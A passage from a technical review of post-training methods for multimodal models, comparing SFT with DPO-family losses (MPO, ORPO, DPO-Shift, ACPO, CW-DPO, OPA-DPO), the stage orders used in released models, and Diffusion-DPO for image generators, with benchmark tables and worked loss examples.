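| Training | M3CoT, direct | M3CoT, step by step | MathVista, direct | MathVista, step by step | POPE, direct | POPE, step by step |
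|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 57.0 | 58.3 | 56.8 | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| SFT on chosen answers | 63.9 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| MPO | 77.2 | 79.2 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 87.0 | 88.1 |

The paper's headline gain on MathVista, from 58.3% to 67.0%, compares the old model's direct answers with the new model's step-by-step answers. When both models reason step by step, the gain is 10.2 points, of which SFT alone achieved 7.4. On M3CoT, SFT alone achieved 10.8 of the 22.2 points gained. Comparing preferred answers with rejected ones during training therefore accounts for about half of the improvement on M3CoT and a quarter on MathVista. MMPR includes questions from M3CoT's training set, which also makes M3CoT the easier test.

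Preference training did not lower the model's average score on text benchmarks, even though MMPR has no text-only examples. The average across 13 benchmarks was 62.1 before training, 62.0 after SFT and 63.0 after MPO. Most of the increase came from science problems and from following instructions precisely. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.2 to 71.0.

### What the SFT term added to preference training

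Wang and colleagues also trained InternVL2-8B with ten preference losses on pairs made from M3CoT's training questions, and repeated five of the runs with an SFT term. The table gives M3CoT accuracy for those five. cDPO and RobustDPO are versions of DPO that allow for wrong labels, and AOT compares the distributions of rewards for chosen and rejected answers.

| Loss | Direct | Step by step | Direct, with SFT term | Step by step, with SFT term |
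|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| RobustDPO | 75.1 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| AOT | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| cDPO | 76.2 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 |

They conclude that DPO and its variants struggle to improve step-by-step reasoning without the SFT term, and that all of them improve it with the term. This is true only of the gap between reasoned and direct answers, which widened with the term for every loss. DPO alone had already raised step-by-step accuracy from 57.0% to 72.7%. Adding the SFT term raised accuracy further for three of the five losses, left it unchanged for BCO and lowered it for cDPO.

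The SFT term still made a large difference where the preference loss had failed. A mixture of DPO and cDPO scored 67.1% on step-by-step reasoning, below plain SFT at 68.5%, and adding the SFT term raised it to 78.4%. A very small weight on the term was not enough, because when Wang and colleagues reduced it in MPO from 1 to 0.01, step-by-step answers again did worse than direct ones.

The quality loss, BCO, matters much less. DPO with an SFT term reached 78.9%, and full MPO, which adds BCO, reached 79.1%. When Wang and colleagues trained both on all of MMPR, MPO did better on MathVista (67.0% against 66.4%) and POPE, while DPO with an SFT term did better on M3CoT (80.4% against 79.2%) and MM-Vet. A developer can start with DPO and an SFT term and add BCO only if it improves results on the tests relevant to their application.

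These experiments don't show that likelihood displacement caused the poor reasoning. The SFT term also teaches the model to write long explanations, which would help even if the chosen answers had never lost probability.

The learning rate also had a strong effect. MPO worked best at 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the default for DPO, and did much worse at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Updating the reference model every few steps, as a variant called TR-DPO does, reduced step-by-step accuracy to 66.8% while direct accuracy stayed at 75.9%. The reference model should therefore stay frozen even when an SFT term is present.

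### Other ways to add a demonstration loss

In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already added a demonstration loss to multimodal DPO, but they computed it on SFT data rather than on the chosen answers. They took the idea from InstructGPT and used the loss in their method, HA-DPO, to keep training stable and limit the decline in existing abilities. Because this loss doesn't involve the chosen answers, it can't directly stop their probability from falling.

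HA-DPO also shows that the two answers in a pair can differ too much. To build the pairs, GPT-4 checked image descriptions against detailed annotations and corrected them. At first, the rejected answers were in the model's own style and the chosen ones in GPT-4's, and training on them eventually made the model repeat a single word or sentence. Zhao and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4 rewrite both answers. Good pairs therefore differ clearly in content, as Razin and colleagues recommend, but not in style.

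Liu, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-DPO*, applied the SFT term to the chosen answers. They trained models to answer questions about one image among several, and built the data by adding unrelated images to LLaVA's single-image examples. The chosen answer came from the dataset, and the rejected answer was one the model generated with less than 70% of its attention on the right image when there were two images, or less than 50% when there were five. Average scores on five multi-image benchmarks rose by 3.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 4.3% for InternLM-XC2.5.

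In this setting, the SFT term largely repeats the previous stage, since LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on the same answers without the extra images. Adding it carries little risk as long as those answers are correct. *Looking Back and Forth* (2026), another multi-image method, uses the same combination of losses. Its stated reason is that DPO teaches the model to rank answers without teaching it to reproduce the reasoning in the better one.

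ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed for text models in 2024, merges the two stages completely. It needs no reference model and adds a penalty to the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

L = L_SFT − λ · ln σ(ln(odds of chosen / odds of rejected))

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. If p is 0.8 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, and the penalty before weighting is −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

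In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ORPO scored 73.9% on step-by-step reasoning, compared with 68.5% for SFT and 78.9% for DPO with an SFT term. They attribute ORPO's lower score relative to DPO to its lack of a reference model. However, they applied ORPO to a model that had already been through SFT, so the experiment doesn't test whether ORPO can replace the two stages with one, which is its main attraction.

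### Weakening the push on the rejected answer

Displacement can also be reduced without an SFT term. The downward push on the rejected answer drags the chosen one with it, so several methods multiply b by a factor w between 0 and 1:

L = −ln σ(β(a − w · b))

Ordinary DPO has w = 1. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) either keep w constant or change it steadily during training. They proved that a smaller w raises the chosen answer's probability after a single update whenever changes that make one answer more probable also make the other more probable. This condition held for 71.4% of the pairs they checked. But a smaller w usually makes the model worse at telling the two answers apart, so they recommend values close to 1.

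Such values change little in the worked example. When w is 0.95, the update that makes the chosen answer less probable still has the lower loss, 0.387 compared with 0.517. The two losses are equal, at 0.554, only when w falls to 0.5. Yang and colleagues trained text models and got better results on MT-Bench than with DPO.

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets w according to the gap between the two answers' rewards, βa and βb. The target for this gap is 0.1 times the combined length of the answers. While the gap is below the target, w stays near 1. Once the gap exceeds the target, w shrinks until βa − w · βb equals the target.

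Suppose each answer has 20 tokens, so the target is 4, and the rewards are 2 and −5. The gap is 7, so w becomes 0.4 to bring it down to the target (2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4). Because the sigmoid now receives 4 instead of 7, the push on the chosen answer is about 20 times as strong as in DPO, and the push on the rejected answer about 8 times. ACPO therefore protects the chosen answer by changing the balance between the two pushes, although Huang and colleagues describe it as easing the penalty on the rejected answer.

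Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models that had been through SFT but no preference stage. The table gives their POPE scores.

| Model | No preference training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Shift | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 88.48 | 86.89 | 88.71 | 89.00 | 89.22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.80 | 86.85 | 85.57 | 86.87 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models worse at saying which objects are present, and ACPO made them slightly better. On the larger model, DPO-Shift, which uses a constant factor, did nearly as well as ACPO. The two methods are also more similar than they seem, because Huang and colleagues limited w to between 0.3 and 0.95 in practice and used 0.95 for DPO-Shift. Two answers with a combined length of 650 tokens would have a target of 65, but the average gap reached only about 30, so w would stay at 0.95 and ACPO would behave just like DPO-Shift.

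Huang and colleagues blame DPO's poorer results on displacement, which they say makes a model rely on language habits instead of the image. Their measurements support this only in part. Under DPO, the average reward of the chosen answers rose, then fell to about +2. With β at 0.1, that still makes the chosen answers e²⁰ times as probable as under the reference model. Their probability had fallen from its peak but not below its starting value, so this was not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The study also doesn't test DPO with an SFT term, the most obvious comparison, and its 320,000 preference pairs are not public.

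Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, a paper from the CVPR 2026 conference, base w on how improbable the rejected answer has become. Their method, CW-DPO, aims to avoid wasting updates on answers that the model would almost never write. The factor is

w = σ((average log-probability per token of the rejected answer − floor) / τ)

With a floor of −3 and τ = 0.5, a rejected answer that averages −1.5 per token gets a factor of 0.95, and one that averages −4.5 gets 0.05.

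Before this, CW-DPO runs a softened form of SFT that also uses wrong answers:

L = −ln p(right answer) + λ · max(0, C + ln p(wrong answer))

The second term penalises a wrong answer only when its probability is above e⁻ᶜ, so it sets an upper limit on the probability of wrong answers. This is the opposite of the paper's explanation, which is that the term keeps wrong answers probable enough to stop the model from becoming overconfident. The term may still help, but not for that reason.

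The method did well in tests on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The CIDEr column shows how closely the model's captions of COCO photographs match human-written ones, and MMMU is a set of exam questions with images.

| Training | COCO captions, CIDEr | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 |
| Standard SFT | 136.5 | 71.8 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 |
| CW-DPO, softened SFT only | 140.7 | 72.9 |
| CW-DPO with a fixed factor | 141.5 | 73.6 |
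| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 |

Softened SFT accounts for most of the improvement over standard SFT on captions, and the variable factor accounts for 1.1 points. CW-DPO also kept the model's confidence closer to its accuracy than DPO did. The average gap between the two, called calibration error, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 under CW-DPO. The rejected answers were captions that GPT-4o had altered slightly, so few of them can have been easy to reject. The variable factor might matter more on cruder pairs.

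### When the chosen answer is flawed

Methods that put an SFT term on the chosen answer treat that answer as a demonstration. A preference label doesn't justify this, because it indicates only that the other answer was worse. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, some of the safety pairs contained two harmful answers. DPO learns a ranking from such a pair, but an SFT term trains the model to write the less harmful answer.

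The SFT term is a particular risk when both answers share a mistake. Suppose both descriptions of the boat begin by wrongly saying that one of the men is fishing and differ only afterwards. Those opening tokens cancel out of a − b, so DPO doesn't directly change their probability, but the SFT term makes them more probable, just as it does the correct tokens.

Much of MMPR is open to this problem. Where a question has no known answer, the two answers in each pair share their first half, and nobody has checked the chosen one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen answers may not be perfect, but argue that they still rank higher because a completion written without the image will contain more hallucinations. That argument justifies the DPO term but not the SFT term. In an average pair, the SFT term raises the probability of about 105 tokens of the chosen answer that the DPO term does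 not push up.

Questions with known answers are safer, but when a response reaches the right answer by luck, its faulty reasoning still becomes a demonstration. With human corrections, the SFT term also brings back the incentive to guess at details the model can't see.

The ablations in favour of the SFT term used M3CoT, where every question has a known answer, so they don't measure this drawback. Until someone does, a developer can apply the SFT term only to chosen answers that have passed a check and train on the remaining pairs with the preference loss alone. If few answers can be checked, it is better to compute the SFT loss on trusted demonstrations, as HA-DPO does. Logging the average log-probability of the chosen answers during training will show whether this is enough to keep them likely.

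## The order of training stages in released models

Adding an SFT term to the preference loss has not replaced the separate SFT stage. All the released models compared below went through SFT first, and their recipes differ mainly in what comes after it.

### Why demonstrations come first

The preference stage needs answers that differ in quality. Suppose a developer samples eight answers to each question and needs at least one correct and one wrong answer to form a pair. If the model is right 1% of the time, the developer gets a pair for 8% of the questions. If it is right 40% of the time, that rises to 98%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checks each answer against a known result, also needs both correct and wrong answers to a question when it uses GRPO.

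The developer could take the answers from other models instead, but DPO's optimal policy only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that the reference model is extremely unlikely to give remains very unlikely. For example, if the reference probability is 10⁻³⁰ and the reward multiplies it by e³⁰, or about 10¹³, the result is only about 10⁻¹⁷. Running SFT first makes the right kind of answer probable in the model that DPO then uses as its reference.

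Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that many multimodal DPO methods face this obstacle. Suppose the chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −200, while answers of the same length that the model would write itself have about −60. A few updates raise the chosen answer to −140 and leave the rejected one unchanged. With β at 0.1, β(a − b) is now 6, and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped to 1/200 of its initial value. The loss is almost zero, but the chosen answer is still e⁸⁰ times less probable than the answers the model would write itself.

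They conclude that DPO can never learn an answer with a near-zero reference probability. Taken literally, this is too strong, because almost every long answer has a tiny probability. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.7, the whole answer's probability is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, even though the model could easily have written it. A more useful test compares the answer's average log-probability per token with that of the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues use this average in their experiments.

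### OPA-DPO: fine-tuning on the corrections before DPO

Corrected answers look close to on-policy, since most of their words come from the model being trained. But the few words that the corrector inserts may be ones the model considers very unlikely. Yang and colleagues therefore train the model to write the corrected answers before they run DPO. They call the method OPA-DPO, for on-policy alignment, and tested it on LLaVA-1.5 in four steps:

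1. The model answers 4,800 prompts about images from RLAIF-V's dataset.
2. GPT-4V sees the image, the model's answer and the answer that RLAIF-V's data marks as preferred. It rates how badly each sentence hallucinates and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. The model goes through two epochs of SFT, with LoRA, on both the rewritten answers and RLAIF-V's preferred ones.
4. The resulting model becomes the reference for four epochs of DPO, in which both kinds of answer are chosen over the model's original one.

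The DPO loss also includes a term that compares the same answer given an intact image and a partly masked one, and an anchor that pushes the probability of chosen answers above their reference probability. The anchor has a similar effect to an SFT term. Removing it raised the share of AMBER descriptions in which the 7-billion-parameter model fell into endless repetition from 0.6% to 6.7%.

The table shows the effects of steps 3 and 4 separately. The hallucination rate is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucination. Coverage is the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. All figures are percentages.

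| Training | AMBER hallucination, 7B | AMBER coverage, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER hallucination, 13B | AMBER coverage, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| SFT only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.3 |

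Running both stages clearly works best, but it is less clear whether SFT helps by letting DPO learn what it otherwise couldn't. On AMBER, DPO lowered the smaller model's hallucination rate by 12.1 points without SFT and by 11.6 points after it, so the two stages' effects were roughly additive. For the larger model, DPO's effect doubled from 4.3 points without SFT to 8.6 after it, as expected under that explanation. On Object HalBench, DPO removed fewer points after SFT than without it at both sizes, partly because there were fewer hallucinations left.

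The model's probabilities provide more direct support. Yang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token of 200 answers that GPT-4V had changed substantially. DPO alone hardly affected it, whereas SFT followed by DPO raised it considerably. For the smaller model, they found that the average KL divergence per token from the original model was 0.039 after DPO alone and 0.276 after SFT alone. Some of this difference is due to the learning rate, which started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for DPO.

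The downside was a more cautious model. Coverage fell by more than three points at both sizes. The smaller model also answered "yes" less often, and its accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. DPO caused the smaller model's loss of coverage, since SFT alone increased coverage.

RLAIF-V avoids the mismatch without an extra SFT stage, because both answers in each of its pairs come from the model being trained. With 16,000 samples, it reached a hallucination rate of 16.2% on AMBER and 38% on MMHal-Bench, compared with OPA-DPO's 11.6% and 45%. The extra stage helps most when the model's own answers tend to share a mistake, because ranking them then cannot supply the correction.

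### Pipelines of released models

*InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models trained with SFT and then MPO, a form of preference optimisation. Its successor, InternVL3.5 (2025), adds online reinforcement learning after MPO. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes SFT followed by preference optimisation, using DPO, but Alibaba replaced DPO with reinforcement learning in Qwen3-VL, released later that year.

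Meta changed its order between generations as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes applying DPO soon after SFT in the versions that accept images. For Llama 4, Meta put online reinforcement learning between a light SFT stage and a light DPO stage, according to its April 2025 announcement.

Apertus 1.5 has the most fully documented recent training recipe. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the supercomputing centre CSCS lead this open family of models. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters and accept text, images and audio.

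| Model | Stages after pre-training | Data | Images in the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with image input | SFT, DPO, rejection sampling, short final SFT | Image conversations; human and synthetic comparisons; a small high-quality set at the end | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-VL | SFT, DPO | About 2 million demonstrations, half of them text only | Yes, with some text-only pairs |
| InternVL3 | SFT, MPO | 21.7 million demonstrations; about 300,000 preference samples | Yes |
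| Llama 4 | Light SFT, online RL, light DPO | Harder examples, after Meta removed easy ones | Not stated |
| InternVL3.5 | SFT, MPO, online RL | Offline pairs, then questions with known answers | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL | SFT, distillation, RL | Checkable tasks, and open tasks scored by rules or a judge model | No separate stage that trains on pairs |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | SFT, long-context SFT, RL, online DPO, SDPO | 349,300 RL prompts; 242,688 prompts for online DPO; 8,354 for SDPO | No |
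| Apertus 1.5, 70B | SFT, long-context SFT, RL, offline DPO, online DPO | 349,300 RL prompts; 245,898 offline pairs; 242,688 prompts for online DPO | No |

SFT itself can take more than one stage, as it did for Apertus. After SFT on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, fell from 54.8 to 8.3 at a length of 262,144 tokens. Before starting reinforcement learning, the team restored the model's long-context ability with a second SFT stage, in which 63% of the tokens came from short multimodal examples and 30% from long ones.

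### What MPO added to InternVL3

Zhu and colleagues report average scores on seven tests of reasoning about images, five of them mathematical, before and after the preference stage.

| Parameters | 1B | 2B | 8B | 9B | 14B | 38B | 78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 24.6 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 46.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| After MPO | 25.1 | 32.4 | 44.3 | 43.1 | 49.9 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| Gain | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

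The larger models generally gained more, though a single test can have a large effect on these averages. At 38 billion parameters, the DynaMath score rose from 22.2% to 35.3%, which accounts for 1.9 points of the 4.5-point average gain. At 1 billion, the average rose only because the MathVision score rose by 5 points; the total over the other six tests fell. The score on MMMU, the exam questions, changed by no more than 1.3 points at any size.

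The source of the answers may help explain the pattern. Zhu and colleagues generated them with the SFT versions of the 8-, 38- and 78-billion-parameter models, then trained every size on the same data. The 1- and 2-billion-parameter models were therefore trained on answers that all came from much larger models. If Yang and colleagues are right, DPO should be least effective on such answers. But the 14-billion-parameter model generated none of the answers either and still gained more than the 8-billion-parameter one, so small models may just have less capacity to improve.

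Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the algorithm because the MPO data is a subset of the SFT data. But some of the gains may come from further training on sampled answers rather than from the comparisons, since the models had not seen these answers during SFT even where the questions were the same. InternVL3 has no control for this, unlike the original MPO experiments, where SFT on the chosen answers alone achieved most of the gain on MathVista.

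### Preferences after verifiable rewards

Newer pipelines use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for much of their reasoning training. A program can check any number of new answers to a mathematics problem, and the policy can't raise its score by exploiting a reward model's bias towards longer answers. The preference stage then either comes later, as in Llama 4 and Apertus 1.5, or is no longer separate, as in Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL still uses preferences in the form of a judge model's scores on open-ended requests, since no program can check whether a description is useful.

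Apertus's reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, instructions with checkable constraints and several kinds of reasoning. Images appeared in 50,000 of the 349,300 prompts. The rewards did not measure style, and after this stage the 70-billion-parameter model's answers averaged only 253 tokens.

Preference training brought the average length back up to 495 tokens. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares different models' answers to text requests, rose from 25.9 to 59.4. The extra length could account for part of this gain. But the share of degenerate outputs also fell, from 10.6% to 3.3%, and the model's average over the team's development tests rose from 55.3% to 61.2%. The smaller model's average rose from 49.3% to 54.8%.

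Online DPO was enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it made the larger model's answers short and brittle, so Xu and colleagues gave the larger model a round of offline DPO before the online stage. They had 24 models, ranging from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, answer each prompt. A judge model rated the answers, and the highest- and lowest-rated ones formed the preference pair. These answers were off-policy, which probably helped, because they included fuller answers than the larger model wrote itself.

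Neither DPO stage used images, audio or long contexts. Xu and colleagues list gains for this stage in areas such as chat, knowledge, mathematics, safety and tool use. These gains don't show that preference training made the models better at describing images, and a developer who wants that improvement needs preference pairs that include images or an image-based reward.

To study instruction following, Xu and colleagues compared several ways to continue training the smaller model from the same SFT checkpoint. IFEval tests whether answers meet constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, and Multi-IF extends this to conversations with several turns.

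| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO, guided only by a judge model, roughly matched reinforcement learning that used a program to check the constraints. Combining the two worked best, but that run also had the most training. Xu and colleagues didn't try online DPO before reinforcement learning, so their experiment shows that the stages complement each other but not which should come first.

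The 8-billion-parameter model also went through self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which aligns it with a published charter of principles. A judge model reads an answer along with the charter and writes advice on how to improve it. The software then recomputes the model's probabilities for the answer with this advice in the prompt, and trains the model to match them without the advice. The stage took only 117 steps. The team left it out of the larger model because its mathematics scores had fallen. After the release, they traced the fall to a tokenizer configuration that was inconsistent between stages, rather than to SDPO itself.

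InternVL3.5 uses the opposite order, with offline preference optimisation before online reinforcement learning. Offline pairs take little compute to reuse, and a model that already solves more of the problems gives GRPO-style training more groups with both right and wrong answers. Meta argued against heavy offline training when it announced Llama 4, saying that too much SFT and DPO can over-constrain a model and limit what it explores during online training. These arguments can both be true, since the first applies to problems the model almost never solves and the second to a model that has settled on one way of answering.

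The content of the SFT stage also influences later reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of their smaller model on text with written-out reasoning, and another on the same text plus multimodal examples, many of which also had written-out reasoning. They then trained both with text-only reinforcement learning. The second copy kept or extended its lead over the first on mathematics and kept it on other reasoning tasks. All of these tests used text, so they don't show whether visual reasoning survived equally well, and each result comes from a single run.

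### PRISM: a stage between SFT and reinforcement learning

SFT can also make a good model worse. In *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-VL models that were already instruction-tuned and fine-tuned them on 1.37 million demonstrations written by Google's Gemini models. Average scores on seven image benchmarks, four of them mathematical, fell by 2.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models lost some of their own ability without fully acquiring Gemini's. For example, the models' image descriptions after SFT listed more details than the demonstrations did.

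Their method, PRISM, adds a stage of on-policy distillation to repair this. The model learns from its own answers, which a second model, the discriminator, compares with Gemini's:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, each with a description of the image followed by its reasoning.
2. The discriminator gives one score to the description and another to the reasoning. A weighted average of the two is the reward.
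3. The model trains on these rewards with GRPO.
4. The discriminator trains to score Gemini's answer above the model's, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as an ordinary reward model.

Steps 1 to 4 repeat for 500 training steps. Each comparison is in effect a preference pair in which the demonstration is always preferred, so no judge is needed. The discriminator keeps learning as the model changes, which makes it harder to exploit than a fixed reward model. Wang and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model, because this stage is meant to move the model away from it.

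The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on 2,000 problems, where 80% of the reward depends on the answer and 20% on the format. The table gives the average benchmark scores in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 59.7 | 63.3 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 58.1 |
| SFT, distillation | 57.2 | 59.3 |
| SFT, GRPO | 61.8 | 63.3 |
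| SFT, distillation, GRPO | 66.2 | 69.3 |

Distillation alone barely improved the scores, but the models then gained much more from GRPO. PRISM also led by 3.1 to 5.4 points when Wang and colleagues replaced GRPO with one of its variants, DAPO or GSPO. The runs without distillation received extra reinforcement learning steps to make up for the missing stage.

On the smaller model, most of PRISM's 4.4-point gain depended on the design of its discriminator. The final score was 61.8% without any distillation and only 62.3% with a discriminator that couldn't see the images. Wang and colleagues say that, in the second case, the model learned to imitate the style of the demonstrations without using the images. Replacing the discriminator's mixture of specialised networks with a single network gave 62.8%.

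Skipping SFT reduced the final score to 49.4%, well below that of the original model. The discriminator easily distinguished the model's answers from Gemini's, and its scores no longer provided useful guidance. This result supports putting SFT before a stage that compares the model's answers with demonstrations. But it doesn't show that a capable instruction-tuned model needs another round of SFT before ordinary reinforcement learning, because the study doesn't report GRPO applied directly to the original model. At 8 billion parameters, SFT followed by GRPO only returned the average score to its starting level, so GRPO alone could well have done better.

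The choice of problems may also have favoured PRISM. Wang and colleagues kept the problems that the model solved 20% to 80% of the time after distillation. If the runs without distillation used the same problems, their difficulty suited PRISM's model better than the models in those runs.

### What closed laboratories disclose

The companies that make the strongest closed models publish much less about their training order. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V (2023) describes pre-training on text and images, followed by RLHF. Google's first Gemini report (2023) lists SFT, reward modelling and RLHF. Neither gives the number of demonstrations and comparisons, and both came out before verifiable rewards became common, so they are a poor guide to how these companies train their models now.

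Zhu and colleagues compare InternVL3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and list no public weights or training data for any of those three. Xu and colleagues note that most developers who release weights still keep the data and recipe to themselves.

Outsiders can't measure what the preference stage contributed to a closed model because they can't test the model as it was before that stage. For the smaller Apertus model, the team released a checkpoint from after each stage (pre-training, SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and SDPO), so anyone can run an image benchmark on each one.

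### Choosing an order

SFT on corrected answers followed by DPO is a good way to reduce hallucinations in descriptions when the budget covers only a few thousand corrections. It suits uses where a false statement does more harm than an omission. If the model's own samples already include accurate answers, the developer can skip SFT on corrections and apply DPO to the existing SFT model using those samples.

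For reasoning about charts and diagrams, SFT followed by MPO needs the least infrastructure, because the developer can prepare all the preference pairs in advance. Online reinforcement learning is worth adding when a program can check the answers and the model solves some, but not all, of the problems. For a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters, the small gains in InternVL3 are a reason to try pairs generated by the model itself before pairs written by larger models.

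A general assistant benefits from preference optimisation as the last training stage, as in Ministral 3's reasoning versions, because reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can leave its answers too short. If the assistant has to describe images well, some of the preference data should contain images, and the judge has to accept images as input.

A developer who starts from a strong instruction-tuned model should test whether more SFT helps before adding further stages. The comparison that takes the least compute is a short reinforcement learning run from each model, the original and the fine-tuned one, on the same problems. If the fine-tuned model does worse after these runs, the developer can drop the SFT stage or try a repair stage such as PRISM's.

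## When the output is speech or an image

Models that produce pictures or sound also learn from demonstrations first and preferences second. For an image generator, a demonstration is a prompt with a picture, and a preference pair is a prompt with two pictures. However, most image generators are diffusion models, which don't build their output token by token and so lack the token probabilities that the DPO loss needs.

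### Replacing log-probability with denoising error

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Qwen-Image-2.0, an Alibaba model, normally takes 40, according to *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). During training, the software mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε, and the model predicts the difference between the two. In a common version called flow matching, the mixture and the loss are

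x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

error = ‖v(x_t, t, prompt) − (ε − x₀)‖²

Here v is the model's prediction, and t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). SFT typically uses the same loss on a smaller set of carefully chosen pictures.

DPO needs the probability of the finished image, which is impractical to compute because many denoising paths can lead to it. Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023 to get around this problem. As *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains, they replaced the loss over a whole path with an upper bound that can be estimated from single steps. They then approximated each step's log-probability using the denoising error, where a lower error means a higher probability.

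*Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on the model that preceded Qwen-Image-2.0, gives a flow-matching version. For each pair, the software picks a random t, adds noise to both pictures and measures the policy's and the reference model's errors on each. The loss is

L = −ln σ(−β · (policy gap − reference gap))

where each gap is a model's error on the chosen picture minus its error on the rejected one. The table shows two possible updates with invented errors, averaged over all the numbers that represent a picture.

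| | Reference model | Policy, update A | Policy, update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on chosen picture | 0.2000 | 0.1999 | 0.2010 |
| Error on rejected picture | 0.2200 | 0.2201 | 0.2212 |
| Gap | −0.0200 | −0.0202 | −0.0202 |

The policy's gap is only 0.0002 lower than the reference model's. With β at 0.1, a common value for text, the loss barely moves from its starting value of 0.693. With β at 5,000, the value that *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) uses for Diffusion-DPO, the loss falls to 0.313. A β from a language-model recipe therefore doesn't carry over.

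Both updates give the same loss, but update B makes the model worse at denoising even the picture that people preferred. This is the counterpart of likelihood displacement. Adding the plain denoising error on the preferred picture to the loss would favour update A, as the SFT term does for text.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, describes an early test of Diffusion-DPO on a large model. The developers applied it with LoRA to versions with 2 and 8 billion parameters, for 4,000 and 2,000 steps respectively. They report that the images generally became more attractive and the text in them was better spelled. People compared the models on 128 captions, with about three votes per caption, so the study was too small to detect modest differences.

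### Pictures made of tokens

*Emu3* (2024) describes a model that avoids the problem. It represents a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and predicts them one at a time, so ordinary DPO applies.

Emu3's automated scores fell slightly after DPO. Its developers suggest that their preference data emphasised overall beauty, which the automated tests don't measure. This is plausible, but only a comparison by people could confirm it. On DPG, however, which uses long, detailed prompts, Emu3 scored higher with DPO (81.6) than without it (80.6, as listed in *Qwen-Image Technical Report*).

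An image generator built on a language model can't always be trained with ordinary DPO. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that predicts text token by token but produces images by denoising, so it needs a diffusion form of DPO.

### From selected pictures to online reinforcement learning

The developers trained Qwen-Image with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. For SFT, they organised pictures by subject and had people select examples that addressed the model's weaknesses. The pictures had to be clear, detailed, bright and photorealistic.

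For DPO, the model generated several pictures per prompt from different random starting noise, and annotators picked the best and the worst. Some prompts came with a reference picture. If the generated pictures differed greatly from it, annotators marked the worst as rejected, and the reference could serve as the chosen picture. For prompts without a reference, annotators could also report that every picture was unsatisfactory.

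The developers used DPO for most of the preference training because it needs only one denoising step per picture and no sampling during training. They reserved GRPO, which generates whole pictures and scores them with a reward model, for a smaller final refinement.

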